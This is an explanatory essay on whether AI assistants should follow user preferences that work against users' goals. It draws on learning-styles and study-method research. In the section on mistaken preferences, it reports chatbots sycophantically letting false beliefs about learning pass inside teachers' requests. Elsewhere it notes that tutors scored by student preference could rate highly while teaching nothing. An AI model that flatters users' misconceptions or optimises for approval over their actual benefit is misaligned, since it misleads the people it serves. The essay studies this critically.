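# Should AI assistants cater to user preferences that do not serve user interests?

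## What does it mean for a preference not to serve the person who has it?

People tell AI assistants what they want done and often how they want it done, such as briefly, without jargon, or as a table. Developers build assistants to follow these preferences, and doing so usually gives users what they need. But a person can get exactly the help they asked for and end up no closer to the goal they wanted it for, or further from it. Psychologists know this gap between what people prefer and what helps them best from research on learning, where they can measure what students like separately from what they remember. How an assistant should respond to the gap is a newer and partly philosophical question.

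Suppose a user who wants to pass a statistics exam next month writes to an assistant, "I am a visual learner, so teach me statistics only with diagrams." The user assumes that diagrams will help because people who like pictures learn more from them. This is an example of what psychologists call the matching hypothesis, which holds that people learn more when taught in their preferred learning style. Research has found little support for it.

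In 2012, Dekker and colleagues designed a questionnaire on teachers' beliefs about the brain. They count as true the statement that learners show preferences for the mode in which they receive information, but count as false the statement that learners do better when taught in their preferred mode. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* explains how people easily move from the first belief to the second: they have opinions about how they like to take in information, and assume that the way they like is the way that works.

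Studying with "only" diagrams, as the user asked, may also leave them unprepared for the exam for a second reason, unrelated to learning styles. A picture of two bell curves, one narrow and one wide, shows clearly what it means for data to be spread out, but it gives no practice in calculating the spread from a column of figures, which the exam may well require.

Some developers design for requests like this one. In *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models*, Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda (2026) reviewed 41 studies on this combination. They acknowledge the criticism of learning styles and recommend offering the same content in several formats so that students can choose, but students still have to judge which format works for them.

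Other researchers score tutors by how students respond to them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a tutor that chooses among six teaching styles, such as theorem prover, Socratic guide and concise cheat-sheet, based on which of two answers a student picks. The students are simulated, and the tutor loses points whenever it shows an answer the student would have liked less than the best one available. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), an AI judge compares two tutors by the student's reactions and is told to count complaints and pushback against a tutor even if the tutor adapts afterwards. A tutor whose students were content but learned nothing would score highly on either measure.

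General-purpose assistants pick up preferences from what the user types, from saved settings, and from training, when people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what those people rate highly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone, depth and format as defaults, the assistant's best guess until the user asks for something else. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that training on ratings assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time.

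### Preference, interest and outcome

"Preference" covers several things that can conflict within one person. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a request, a setting or a rating. A *revealed preference* is what their choices show they want. If the visual learner keeps scrolling past the diagrams to find the worked calculations, their stated preference is for diagrams but their revealed preference is for calculations. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the phrase "do as I say, not as I do" for an assistant that sides with the stated preference.

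Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people to compare what users say they value in AI answers with how they rate them. The participants first scored how much seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities were.

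People seem to know at least partly what they want. Participants who cared more about a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, and those who explicitly asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. This evidence suggests that a concrete request predicts what the user will reward better than an abstract priority does. The visual learner's request, "only with diagrams", is very concrete, so it may be a good guide to what they will like, but ratings cannot show whether it will help them learn.

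People can also be poor judges of how to communicate their preferences. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions. Many did not recognise which approach suited them better, and delegated their decisions to the agent that represented their preferences less accurately.

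An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Suppose the visual learner found out that liking pictures does not predict how well someone learns from them, and that the exam is mostly calculations. They might then accept a mix of formats, or they might still want diagrams because they would soon give up without them. Either would be an informed preference.

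A person's *interest* is what is in fact good for them. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person, and some think it comes down to getting what one wants. For now, it is enough to accept that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a developer might align an AI system with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He considers revealed preferences inadequate partly because people make bad choices for many reasons. Informed preferences avoid many of those errors, but not all, since someone can be well informed, reason well about means and still pursue an end that harms them.

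An *outcome* is narrower than an interest. It is an observable result that the person is trying to bring about, here the exam mark. Researchers measure outcomes because nobody can measure an interest directly. A higher mark is good evidence that a lesson served this user's goal, but weaker evidence that it served the user's interests, since the user might have been happier dropping statistics altogether.

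### Four kinds of case

A *mismatch* occurs when satisfying a preference does not advance the interest it was meant to serve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (fitted to what people think they can get). Sorting cases by what has gone wrong, if anything has, helps in deciding how an assistant should answer.

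A *neutral preference* is one that doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a student might ask for every probability problem to be about football instead of playing cards, but would learn the same amount either way. It is natural to grant this request, since the student enjoys the football and loses nothing. If lessons made of diagrams worked exactly as well as other lessons, the visual learner's request would be neutral too. Even a neutral preference can be hard for a human teacher to accommodate, because preparing separate materials for each supposed learning style takes hours, but an assistant can produce them in moments.

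A *mistaken preference* rests on a false belief about what will achieve the person's own goal. The visual learner has one if they ask for diagrams alone because they believe they learn best that way, when a mixture of diagrams, words and calculation would teach them more. They are wrong only about how to reach their goal, so information might be all they need.

An assistant can supply the information only if it notices the false belief, and such beliefs tend to be embedded in practical requests. In early 2025 Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested three chatbots on twenty common misconceptions about learning and the brain (*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*). The chatbots erred in 26 to 27 per cent of their answers when asked directly whether a misconception was true, but let it pass in 51 to 66 per cent when it was built into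 a request a teacher might make, such as one for ideas to help "my visual learners". That range fell to between 14 and 24 per cent when the request also asked them to correct unsupported assumptions. The drop shows that much of the failure lay in how the models interpreted the request. The models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0) are long out of date and the figures pool all twenty misconceptions, so they are no guide to what a current assistant would tell the visual learner.

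Information helps much less with a *preference against one's own judgement*, where someone chooses one thing while knowing that another would serve them better. Suppose a student resolves on Sunday to attempt each problem before looking at the solution. On Wednesday the student asks the assistant for a solution without attempting the problem, and would readily admit that this is a bad idea. Explaining the benefits of practice to this student would be pointless and probably irritating. Gabriel mentions addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting among the reasons people prefer things that harm them. Hyperbolic discounting is a tendency to give rewards extra weight when they are very near, so a person's ranking of two options can flip as the tempting one approaches. The harder question is whether the assistant should follow Sunday's resolution or Wednesday's request, since both came from the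 user.

A student who knowingly chooses the worse study method may still be acting in their own interests. They may have an early shift the next morning and think, on reflection, that sleep matters more this week. An observer couldn't tell this student from one who chose the same method out of weak will. Li (2026) makes the related point in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people's actions may reflect a trade-off with some other value, or the limits of their circumstances.

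In an *apparent mismatch*, the observer has misread the person's goal and nothing is wrong with the preference. For example, someone who wants their photographs sorted by date asks an assistant for a working piece of code. An observer who cares about education may notice, correctly, that the user will learn no programming this way, but the user never wanted to learn programming. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, uses a request for code to explain that reliance on an assistant is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. It adds that things change if the user has expressed a wish to improve their own abilities. The same request from someone enrolled on a programming course may be a real mismatch.

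The right response depends on facts that the request seldom contains. Two users may ask for diagrams in the same words, one because statistics is a hobby and the other because they have an exam in a month. The hobbyist, who will never sit an exam, has made no mistake, and would find a lecture on learning research a nuisance. But if the assistant doesn't mention that research to the other user, they could lose marks they care about.

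Some cases fit more than one category. A pupil who was told at twelve that they were bad at algebra may sincerely describe themselves at twenty as a visual learner. That is an adaptive preference in the sense above, but it also involves a false belief, about what the person can do rather than about diagrams. One corrective sentence would be unlikely to change it.

### How researchers tell whether a method works

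Sorting a preference into one of these kinds requires knowing how the preferred method affects the outcome. Asking users doesn't settle this, because their belief about the method is in doubt. Comparing people who chose diagrams with people who chose something else doesn't settle it either. The students who choose diagrams may be those who already struggle with formulas, and they would then score lower whatever the lessons were like.

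A *randomised comparison* avoids this by taking the choice away. Suppose 200 students join an online statistics course. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to lessons made only of diagrams, and the other 100 to lessons that mix diagrams with words and worked calculations. Because chance decided who got which lessons, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. All 200 students rate the course when it ends, and a week later they sit the same exam.

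| | Diagrams only (average) | Mixed lessons (average) | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam mark, out of 100 | 62 | 68 | 15 | 0.4 in favour of mixed lessons |
| Rating of the course, out of 10 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 in favour of diagrams |

The *standard deviation* measures how widely results spread around their group's average. When marks follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average, which for the mixed group is between 53 and 83. The *effect size* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For the exam, that is (68 − 62) / 15 = 0.4, which means that the average student from the mixed lessons would outscore roughly 66 per cent of the students who had only diagrams.

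Dividing by the standard deviation puts results from different scales into the same unit. Six exam marks and 0.8 rating points are hard to compare, but 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations are not. Here, the students liked one course better but learned more from the other. The drawback is that this unit depends on how varied the students are. If they had all come from the same earlier class, with a standard deviation of 10, the same six marks would have been an effect of 0.6.

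The number of students matters as well. If the two kinds of lesson were equally good, chance would produce a gap of six marks or more in about one in 200 experiments of this size. With ten students in each group, a gap that large would appear in more than a third of experiments.

Even a large and careful experiment gives an average. Some of the 100 students who had only diagrams may have done better than they would have with the mixed lessons, but nobody can identify them because no student took the course both ways. An assistant, however, is helping one user. An average of 0.4 gives it a reason to doubt that diagrams alone are best for the visual learner, but it should doubt this less if that user has passed two earlier exams by studying that way.

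## Do people learn better when taught in the style they prefer?

The term "visual learner" comes from a scheme that sorts people by the sense they supposedly learn through. Under this scheme, visual learners should do best with pictures, auditory learners with speech, and kinaesthetic learners with movement and hands-on work. A later version, VARK, adds a fourth group for people who prefer to read and write. Other schemes use different criteria, such as whether people like to start from concrete experience or from abstract ideas. *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles* (Brown, 2023) cites a count of 71 such schemes.

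Nearly all learning-style tests rely on questionnaires. One for adults asks whether you learn best when you hear a person talk about something, and whether your desk is usually messy. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) accept that these preferences are real and fairly stable, since a person's score on one day predicts their score on another. *The Generalist's Corner*, however, calls most of the questionnaires unreliable.

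People also don't seem to know their own style very well, or to act on it. In one experiment that Brown describes, the style students thought they had matched their questionnaire result in only 44.6 per cent of cases. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* reports that nearly 70 per cent of students who had taken the VARK questionnaire did not study in the way recommended for their style. Their stated preferences differed from their revealed preferences, as described in the previous section.

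Even so, belief in matching is very common. Newton and Salvi (2020), in *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth*, pooled surveys of 15,405 educators in 18 countries and found that 89.1 per cent believed in it, with individual surveys ranging from 58 to 97.6 per cent. They found no sign of a decline over time. Belief may be even more common among the public. In the survey behind *Dispelling the Myth*, 93 per cent of the public endorsed matching, compared with 76 per cent of educators.

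These figures may be too high, because teachers can easily confuse matching with the existence of preferences, which many surveys ask about in similar words. *Neuromyths in Education* (Dekker et al., 2012) reports that 96 per cent of the Dutch teachers surveyed said that preferred styles help people learn, but only 82 per cent said that people have preferences, so some of them can't have been reading closely. Only three of the 37 samples in Newton and Salvi's review were given an explanation of matching before they answered. Belief was measured in two of those three, and was 58 per cent in one and 64 per cent in the other. But both samples consisted of university teachers, and belief was 65 per cent in a third university sample that was given no explanation, so clearer wording may not be why these figures are lower.

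### What a fair test looks like

Pashler and colleagues set out what an experiment must do to support teaching by style. Researchers first sort learners into at least two style groups. They then randomly assign the people in each group to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. The method that works best for one group must differ from the method that works best for the other. Statisticians call this a *crossover interaction*. The matching hypothesis (Pashler and colleagues say "meshing") also requires each group to do best with the method it prefers.

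The scores below come from two invented experiments of this kind. In both, half the learners of each type got a lesson made of diagrams and half got a spoken lesson.

| | Diagram lesson (average mark) | Spoken lesson (average mark) | Better lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A, visual learners | 72 | 64 | Diagrams |
| Experiment A, auditory learners | 61 | 69 | Spoken |
| Experiment B, visual learners | 76 | 62 | Diagrams |
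| Experiment B, auditory learners | 70 | 66 | Diagrams |

Experiment A passes. A school that gave everyone the same lesson would hold back one of the two groups. Experiment B fails because diagrams were better for everybody. A school that moved its auditory learners to the spoken lesson would lower their scores by four marks.

Matching would still appear to help in Experiment B if someone looked only at the averages. Learners whose lesson matched their style averaged 71 (76 and 66), and the rest averaged 66 (62 and 70). With a standard deviation of 15, the five-mark difference is an effect size of 0.33. It appears because diagrams helped visual learners a lot and auditory learners a little. Style predicted how much diagrams would help, but because they helped both groups, there was no reason to teach the groups differently. Pashler and colleagues allow one exception. If a method helped one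 group and did nothing for the other, it might be worth sorting people so that only the first group gets it. They found no real results of that kind.

In a literature of several thousand articles, they found only one study that arguably passed the main test, and they considered it weak. It used about a third of its original 324 students for the key comparison, dropped outlying scores without giving reasons, and reported heavily processed scores instead of the raw ones. Better experiments found evidence against matching lessons to learning styles. Massa and Mayer (2006) gave people an electronics lesson with help screens in either text or pictures, and sorted them by nearly 20 measures of visual and verbal style. Matching showed no benefit by any of these measures, and according to Brown everyone learned more from the pictures.

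Different students may still need different lessons. Pashler and colleagues stress that the best method often depends on what a student already knows, but they doubt that it depends on the student's learning style.

### Two reviews that seem to disagree

For a long time nobody had pooled all the proper tests of matching. In 2024 two education researchers published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) covering 21 studies, 101 effect sizes and 1,712 participants. They had expected matching to fail, but found a modest benefit. The average effect was 0.31 in the abstract and 0.32 in the body of the paper, where the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.07 to 0.57. These figures are Hedges' g, which is the effect size from the previous section adjusted slightly for small samples.

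In several of the studies, an average like that hides the pattern of Experiment B. In 2018 Rassaei had 62 learners of English read passages in which definitions of new words popped up either as text or as audio. Matching had an effect of about +2 on the vocabulary tests for auditory learners and about −1.4 for visual learners, whose matched version was the text. So both groups did much better with audio. Yet the study contributes a positive average effect of about 0.4 to the case for matching.

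Other studies favoured the visual method just as strongly. Cuevas and Dawson (2018) asked students either to picture a set of statements or to think about how the words sounded. Matching had an effect of +2.13 for visual learners and −2.87 for auditory ones, so both groups remembered more when they formed pictures. Results this far apart make the overall average hard to interpret. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, matching would lower scores in more than a third of such experiments.

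The researchers therefore also counted crossovers, including any result where matching came out ahead for at least two styles, by however small a margin. They found crossovers on 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26 per cent. This is weak support for matching, because chance could produce a similar rate, just as two coin flips both come up heads 25 per cent of the time. One of the 11 crossovers consisted of effects of 0.11 and 0.08, and four came from a single study with only 15 verbal learners.

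The coin comparison leaves some room for a real effect in some settings. Two coin flips both come up tails a quarter of the time, but matching came out behind for both groups on only three measures. This imbalance is hard to interpret because measures taken from the same students are not independent, as coin flips are. A few of the crossovers were also large. In one study of English learners watching a lecture with or without captions, matching had an effect of nearly 0.8 in both groups.

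The quality of the studies is a bigger worry. Only five of the 21 met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses education research, and most of the studies with a crossover did not. Studies usually fell short because researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were. Most of the studies also left out people without a clear style. One experiment with ten- and eleven-year-olds kept 34 children and excluded 73. Any benefit may therefore apply only to people with a strong preference, who could be a minority.

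A year later John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary of the University of Melbourne reviewed 17 earlier meta-analyses and reached a much lower figure. The average effect among studies that tested matching was 0.04, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). Whitfield puts the number of participants at about 105,000 in *From Categories to Clarity*. An effect of 0.04 would be about half a mark on the statistics exam in the previous section.

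The two reviews differ partly because they pooled different kinds of data. The 2024 researchers combined individual experiments, using only those that compared matched and unmatched teaching for sensory styles. This left few studies, most of them small, so a few extreme results can move the average a long way. Hattie and O'Leary averaged the averages from earlier reviews, which gives a steadier figure but one that depends on what each earlier team chose to include. The gap is also smaller than it looks, since the lower end of the 2024 interval, 0.07, is close to Hattie and O'Leary's 0.04. Neither average shows whether different learners need different lessons, and the 2024 researchers themselves advise against matching on the basis of theirs.

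Hattie and O'Leary also help explain why research still seems to support learning styles. They looked at studies that correlate students' styles with their grades, and found an average correlation of 0.24, which means style was associated with just under 6 per cent of the variation in achievement. Those studies didn't vary how students were taught, so they can't show whether matching teaching to style helps. Hattie and O'Leary argue that the style questionnaires often measure study strategies instead. A student who ticks "I like to analyse things and break them down" may get better grades because breaking things down is a good way to study. Hattie told EducationHQ that research on styles has been moving away from tests of matching and towards these correlations.

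### Invented styles

Some of the benefit found in the 2024 meta-analysis may come from students' expectations. In an experiment that Stephanie Moser and Joerg Zumbach presented at a conference in 2015, students took a learning-styles test and then received a false result labelling them visualisers or verbalisers. They scored higher when their materials matched the false label, but matching the materials to their actual test results made no difference.

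If a made-up style works as well as a real one, or better, the advantage can't come from how the student's mind handles pictures and words. Students may try harder or feel more confident when a lesson seems to suit them, or they may give up sooner when it doesn't. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because both would produce the same gap between matched and unmatched lessons. The evidence also comes from a single conference paper. Moser and Zumbach later published a study, *Exploring the development and impact of learning styles* (2018), in which matching materials to students' real styles neither improved learning nor made it feel less demanding.

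Expectation could still have affected many of the 21 experiments, because students usually filled in a questionnaire about their style shortly before the lesson. Only three studies clearly gave the questionnaire afterwards. In two, the effects of matching were close to zero, and in the third, pictures tended to help both groups. These results are consistent with the idea that answering the questionnaire first produces some of the apparent benefit of matching, but three studies are too few to settle it.

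### A mostly neutral preference

The evidence suggests that teaching people in the sensory style they prefer makes little difference to how much they learn. Someone's liking for diagrams is little reason to expect that diagrams will teach them more than they would teach anyone else. People do learn less from some methods they like, but the experiments on matching don't show that this is true of sensory styles, and the average effect of matching was slightly positive in both reviews. Pashler and colleagues also warn that many versions of the idea remain untested.

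However, the preference is neutral only when the formats are about equally good for the material. The visual learners in Rassaei's experiment learned fewer words from text because audio suited that task better, whatever the learner's style. Likewise, if diagrams alone leave the statistics student unprepared for the exam's calculations, learning style is not the cause.

When the formats teach equally well, enjoyment is reason enough to give people the one they ask for. Enjoyment might also keep them studying longer, but almost all the experiments lasted a single session, so they could not have detected this.

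An assistant can produce extra versions of a lesson with almost no effort, so the main drawback of granting the request is that it takes time the student could have spent on something else. An assistant can also combine formats. According to the 2024 paper, when a lesson includes pictures, having students listen to the words instead of reading them has an average effect of 0.70, more than twice the paper's figure for matching. This also takes only one version of the lesson.

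Labelling pupils by learning style may do more harm than teaching them in that style. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles*, a guide for schools last reviewed in October 2025, warns that labelling pupils is likely to undermine their belief that effort pays off and give them an excuse for failure. Newton and Salvi give the example of an "auditory learner" who concludes that there is no point in studying art or journalism. Labels may also affect how other people judge a pupil. In a 2023 study described by EducationHQ, parents, teachers and children rated "visual learners" as more intelligent than "hands-on learners".

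So far these harms are plausible but unproven. The 2023 study measured only what people thought of imaginary pupils, and Newton and Salvi mention that many supporters of learning styles think a label can motivate. An assistant can draw the diagrams a user asks for without settling whether labels do harm. It also doesn't need to agree that the user is a visual learner, or remember them as one when they ask for help with something else.

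## When do learners prefer the method that teaches them less?

Liking diagrams makes little difference to how much someone learns from them. Liking easy study can do more harm, because some methods that improve later memory or skill also make studying harder or slower and leave learners feeling that it isn't working. The psychologist Robert Bjork named these methods *desirable difficulties*.

Spacing is one example. A student who spreads three hours of revision over a week usually remembers more in the long run than one who does it all in an evening. Self-testing, or trying to recall material before looking at it again, usually works better than rereading. Interleaving means switching between kinds of problem instead of finishing one kind before starting the next.

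The statistics student from the first section could use all three by working through a shuffled set of problems with the book closed, a few each evening. This would probably feel worse than reading solutions for one long evening. The student would forget things between sessions, make more mistakes, and have to work out which technique each problem needed, but the exam will require that too because its questions won't be grouped by technique.

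Few students study this way. Pan and Bjork, in *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning*, cite surveys in which about 53 per cent of US undergraduates studied a given set of material in a single session before the exam. They also describe a review of ten study techniques that gave its top rating only to spacing and self-testing. Rereading, which is much more popular, got the lowest rating.

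### Why ease is a poor guide

Pan and Bjork explain the appeal of easy study with a theory that every memory has two strengths. *Retrieval strength* is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and *storage strength* is how well established it is. According to the theory, studying something again adds less storage strength when its retrieval strength is already high. If a student reads a worked solution twice in a row, the second reading goes smoothly because the steps are still fresh, but it adds little storage strength. A reading two days later, when the steps have faded, feels harder and adds more.

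Learners notice how easily things come to mind, but they can't directly sense what they will remember next month. People often take this feeling of ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for a sign of learning. Researchers can't observe storage strength directly either, so the case for desirable difficulties depends on experiments that compare study methods.

Students might also avoid a hard method such as self-testing simply because they don't feel like doing it, even though they know it works. Their preference would then go against their own judgement rather than come from a mistaken belief about what works.

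*Perceiving effort as poor learning*, by Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf, examines whether learners choose easier study methods because they mistakenly think they learn more from them, or despite knowing they learn less. In three experiments, people tried an easier and a harder method, rated both, and chose one for future use. Those who found a method more effortful tended to think it taught them less, and were then less likely to choose it. In the experiment that tested long-term memory, people who chose the more effortful method remembered more. This suggests that many learners are mistaken, although the evidence rests on correlations between people's own ratings. A tired student may still reread a chapter while knowing that another method would teach them more.

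### Learning to recognise painters

One well-known experiment shows how strong the mistake can be. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students 72 landscapes and skyscapes, six by each of 12 painters. Each picture appeared for three seconds with the painter's surname underneath. Students saw all six pictures in a row for half of the painters, and saw the other painters' pictures mixed together. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students tried to name the painter of each of several new paintings by the same 12 people.

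In the first round of the test, students identified 61 per cent of the new paintings by painters whose work they had seen mixed, but only 35 per cent of those by painters whose work they had seen grouped. The researchers had expected grouping to work better, since seeing one painter's work in a row should make its common features easier to spot. Kornell and Bjork report an effect size of 0.99 in favour of mixing, which is the gap divided by how much it varied from student to student. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as in the first section, gives about 1.1.

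After the test, the researchers explained mixing and grouping to the students and asked which had helped them more. Although 78 per cent of the students had done better with mixing, 78 per cent said grouping was at least as good. In a second experiment, 80 students only had to say whether a new painting was by an artist they had studied. Mixing again produced better results, but 64 of the 80 said grouping had helped them more.

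The students in the first experiment had just taken a test with right-or-wrong feedback after every answer. But when the researchers asked 28 of them how they had seen each painter's work, their answers for the grouped painters were little better than guesses, so they couldn't connect their scores with the way they had studied. They apparently judged the methods by how the studying had felt.

Mixing probably helps here because seeing different painters side by side draws attention to what distinguishes them. *Why interleaving enhances inductive learning* (Birnbaum, Kornell and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Kang and Pashler in which mixing categories improved learning but leaving time between examples did not. The painters experiment is therefore most relevant to tasks where people must tell similar things apart, such as choosing the right statistical test. It is less informative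 about memory over weeks, since the test began seconds after the last painting.

### A physics class that felt worse and taught more

In the invented statistics course in the first section, students preferred the lessons that taught them less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found the same thing with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two 90-minute classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest) while the other had a lecture on it. For the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. In this *crossover design* (unrelated to the crossover interaction in the previous section), every student experienced both methods and each instructor taught once in each way.

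Both groups received the same slides, handouts and example problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The instructor then gave them the same full solution as in the lecture. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining.

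At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. Neither instructor had seen the questions, and the researcher who wrote them had not seen the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student from an active class outscored about 68 per cent of lecture students but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71 per cent of them. Students were also keener to have all their physics courses taught like the lecture than like the active class.

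Deslauriers and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is fluency. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Fluency can mislead people even when it has no effect on learning. In an earlier experiment that the team describes, people who watched a lecturer speak unclearly and avoid eye contact expected to remember less than people who watched a polished lecturer, but both groups remembered the same amount. Preferring a clear speaker is therefore harmless in itself. The Harvard lectures taught less because students did not attempt each problem.

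Another proposed cause is that beginners are poor judges of their own learning, since it takes some knowledge of physics to tell whether you have understood it. Feeling of learning was more closely related to scores among students who had done better on an earlier test of basic mechanics, though the statistical evidence for this was only moderate. Poor judgement alone wouldn't explain why students erred in favour of lectures instead of at random, so the team suggests that beginners rely on fluency because they have little else to judge by.

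The last cause is that the students had little experience of college classes that demanded this much of them, and may have thought their confusion meant the teaching wasn't working.

Because the materials were identical, the gap in scores most likely came from the students' own attempts at the problems. But each student had only one class of each kind and took the test straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show how much they remembered by the final exam. The instructors also made the lectures as fluent as they could, which probably widened the gap in how the two classes felt to students.

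### Enjoyment and achievement

In 1982 the educational psychologist Richard Clark reviewed studies that measured how much students enjoyed a teaching method and how much they learned from it. He concluded that students often most enjoyed the method that taught them least, because they misjudged how much effort they would need. Weaker students tended to like loosely structured lessons, where their failures were less visible, but learned more with close guidance. Stronger students liked guidance because they expected it to save them work, but learned more when they had to use their own skills.

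Students may sometimes have good reasons to prefer the method that teaches them less. In a 1998 experiment, education researchers asked undergraduates how much practice they liked, and randomly gave them either that amount or the opposite. Students who got more practice scored higher, and matching the amount to their preference made no significant difference. Students still preferred the version with less practice. If it saved them time, some may have reasonably decided that a few extra marks weren't worth the extra practice.

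### Do highly rated teachers teach more?

Many universities judge lecturers partly by student ratings, assuming that students can tell who teaches well. Researchers usually test this in large courses divided into sections, each with its own teacher and a shared final exam. If ratings track learning, sections with highly rated teachers should score higher. In 1981 Cohen pooled such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Universities and researchers have cited that result for decades.

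*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 such studies and found an average correlation of only 0.23. Most of the studies were very small. In 1953, for example, one researcher published two studies of five sections each, with correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Small studies often produce extreme results by chance, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. When Uttl and colleagues looked only at the 34 studies that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, and corrected for the influence of small studies, their estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08.

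A correlation near zero means that ratings are nearly useless for identifying good teachers, not that students prefer bad ones. Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto offer evidence that the correlation is low partly because students don't know how much they have learned. In veterinary medicine, *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) compared course ratings with results on an independent exam and found a small negative correlation of −0.18. Ratings were higher for courses with more A grades.

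*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) found evidence that students give lower ratings to teachers who help them more in the long run. It used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. The academy's calculus teachers set the same exams and split the marking by question, so they couldn't raise their own students' scores by marking generously. All students then had to take later courses that built on calculus. Teachers' ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with how much they raised calculus scores, but −0.31 with how much they raised scores in the later courses. The teacher whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

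These effects on later courses were small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised later scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Popular teachers may have taught narrowly to the exam, which they saw in advance. Alternatively, students with a disappointing calculus mark may have worked harder afterwards, in which case their teachers deserve less credit for the later scores.

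A later study at the US Naval Academy, which also assigns students at random, suggests a different explanation. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) found that teachers who raised scores on a shared final exam also raised results in the next course. Teachers who graded generously harmed later results, perhaps because their students got the impression that the subject needed little work. Teachers with high overall scores on the website Rate My Professors also tended to harm later results. But among teachers whom students found equally difficult, the better-liked ones helped later results more. Students seem to value both good teaching and easy courses, and a single rating combines the two.

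### When following the preference helps

Most of these experiments measured what people learn from a method they can't easily abandon. The Harvard students got credit for completing the tests, and their classes had a fixed length, but someone studying alone can stop. If an hour of mixed practice teaches the statistics student 50% more than an hour of easier practice, the student will still learn more from twelve hours of easier practice than from seven of mixed practice. Teachers give up on unpopular methods too. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a finding that a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, many of them because students complained.

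Psychotherapy provides some of the best evidence that following people's preferences keeps them from quitting. In 2018 Joshua Swift and colleagues pooled studies comparing clients who got the kind of therapy they preferred, or were given a choice, with clients who got neither. Clients whose preferences were met had somewhat better outcomes, with an effect size of 0.28. Clients whose preferences were not met had about 1.8 times the odds of dropping out. These findings may not carry over fully to learning, because therapists often measure success by how clients say they feel, which is harder to separate from satisfaction than a physics score is.

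Having a choice can also be motivating in itself. In 2008 Erika Patall and colleagues pooled 41 studies and found that people who were given choices put in more effort and performed better. Motivation rose most when the choice had no bearing on the teaching. A tutor could therefore let the statistics student choose problems about football and still mix the techniques.

Taking choice away from students may hurt their performance in some conditions. In an experiment by Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990), students did worse on later tasks when their teachers were both under pressure and controlling, for example by giving orders and offering no options. Neither pressure nor controlling teaching was enough alone, so the result doesn't show that insisting on a method is harmful in itself.

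Enjoyment and learning often go together. Ryan, Connell and Plant (1990) had people read texts without telling them that a test would follow. Those who found the reading interesting and enjoyable recalled more of it. Interest may have helped them remember, or they may have enjoyed the texts because they understood them.

Some difficulties aren't desirable. Kornell and Bjork designed a puzzle to favour grouping over mixing. Students had to find the one word that completed six phrases, such as "fire" for "_ truck", "_ wood" and "_ side". When the researchers mixed phrases from different puzzles, students could hardly solve any, and they later remembered 22 per cent of the answers, compared with 34 per cent when each puzzle's phrases came together. Similarly, according to the theory that Pan and Bjork describe, recall strengthens a memory more than rereading only if the attempt succeeds.

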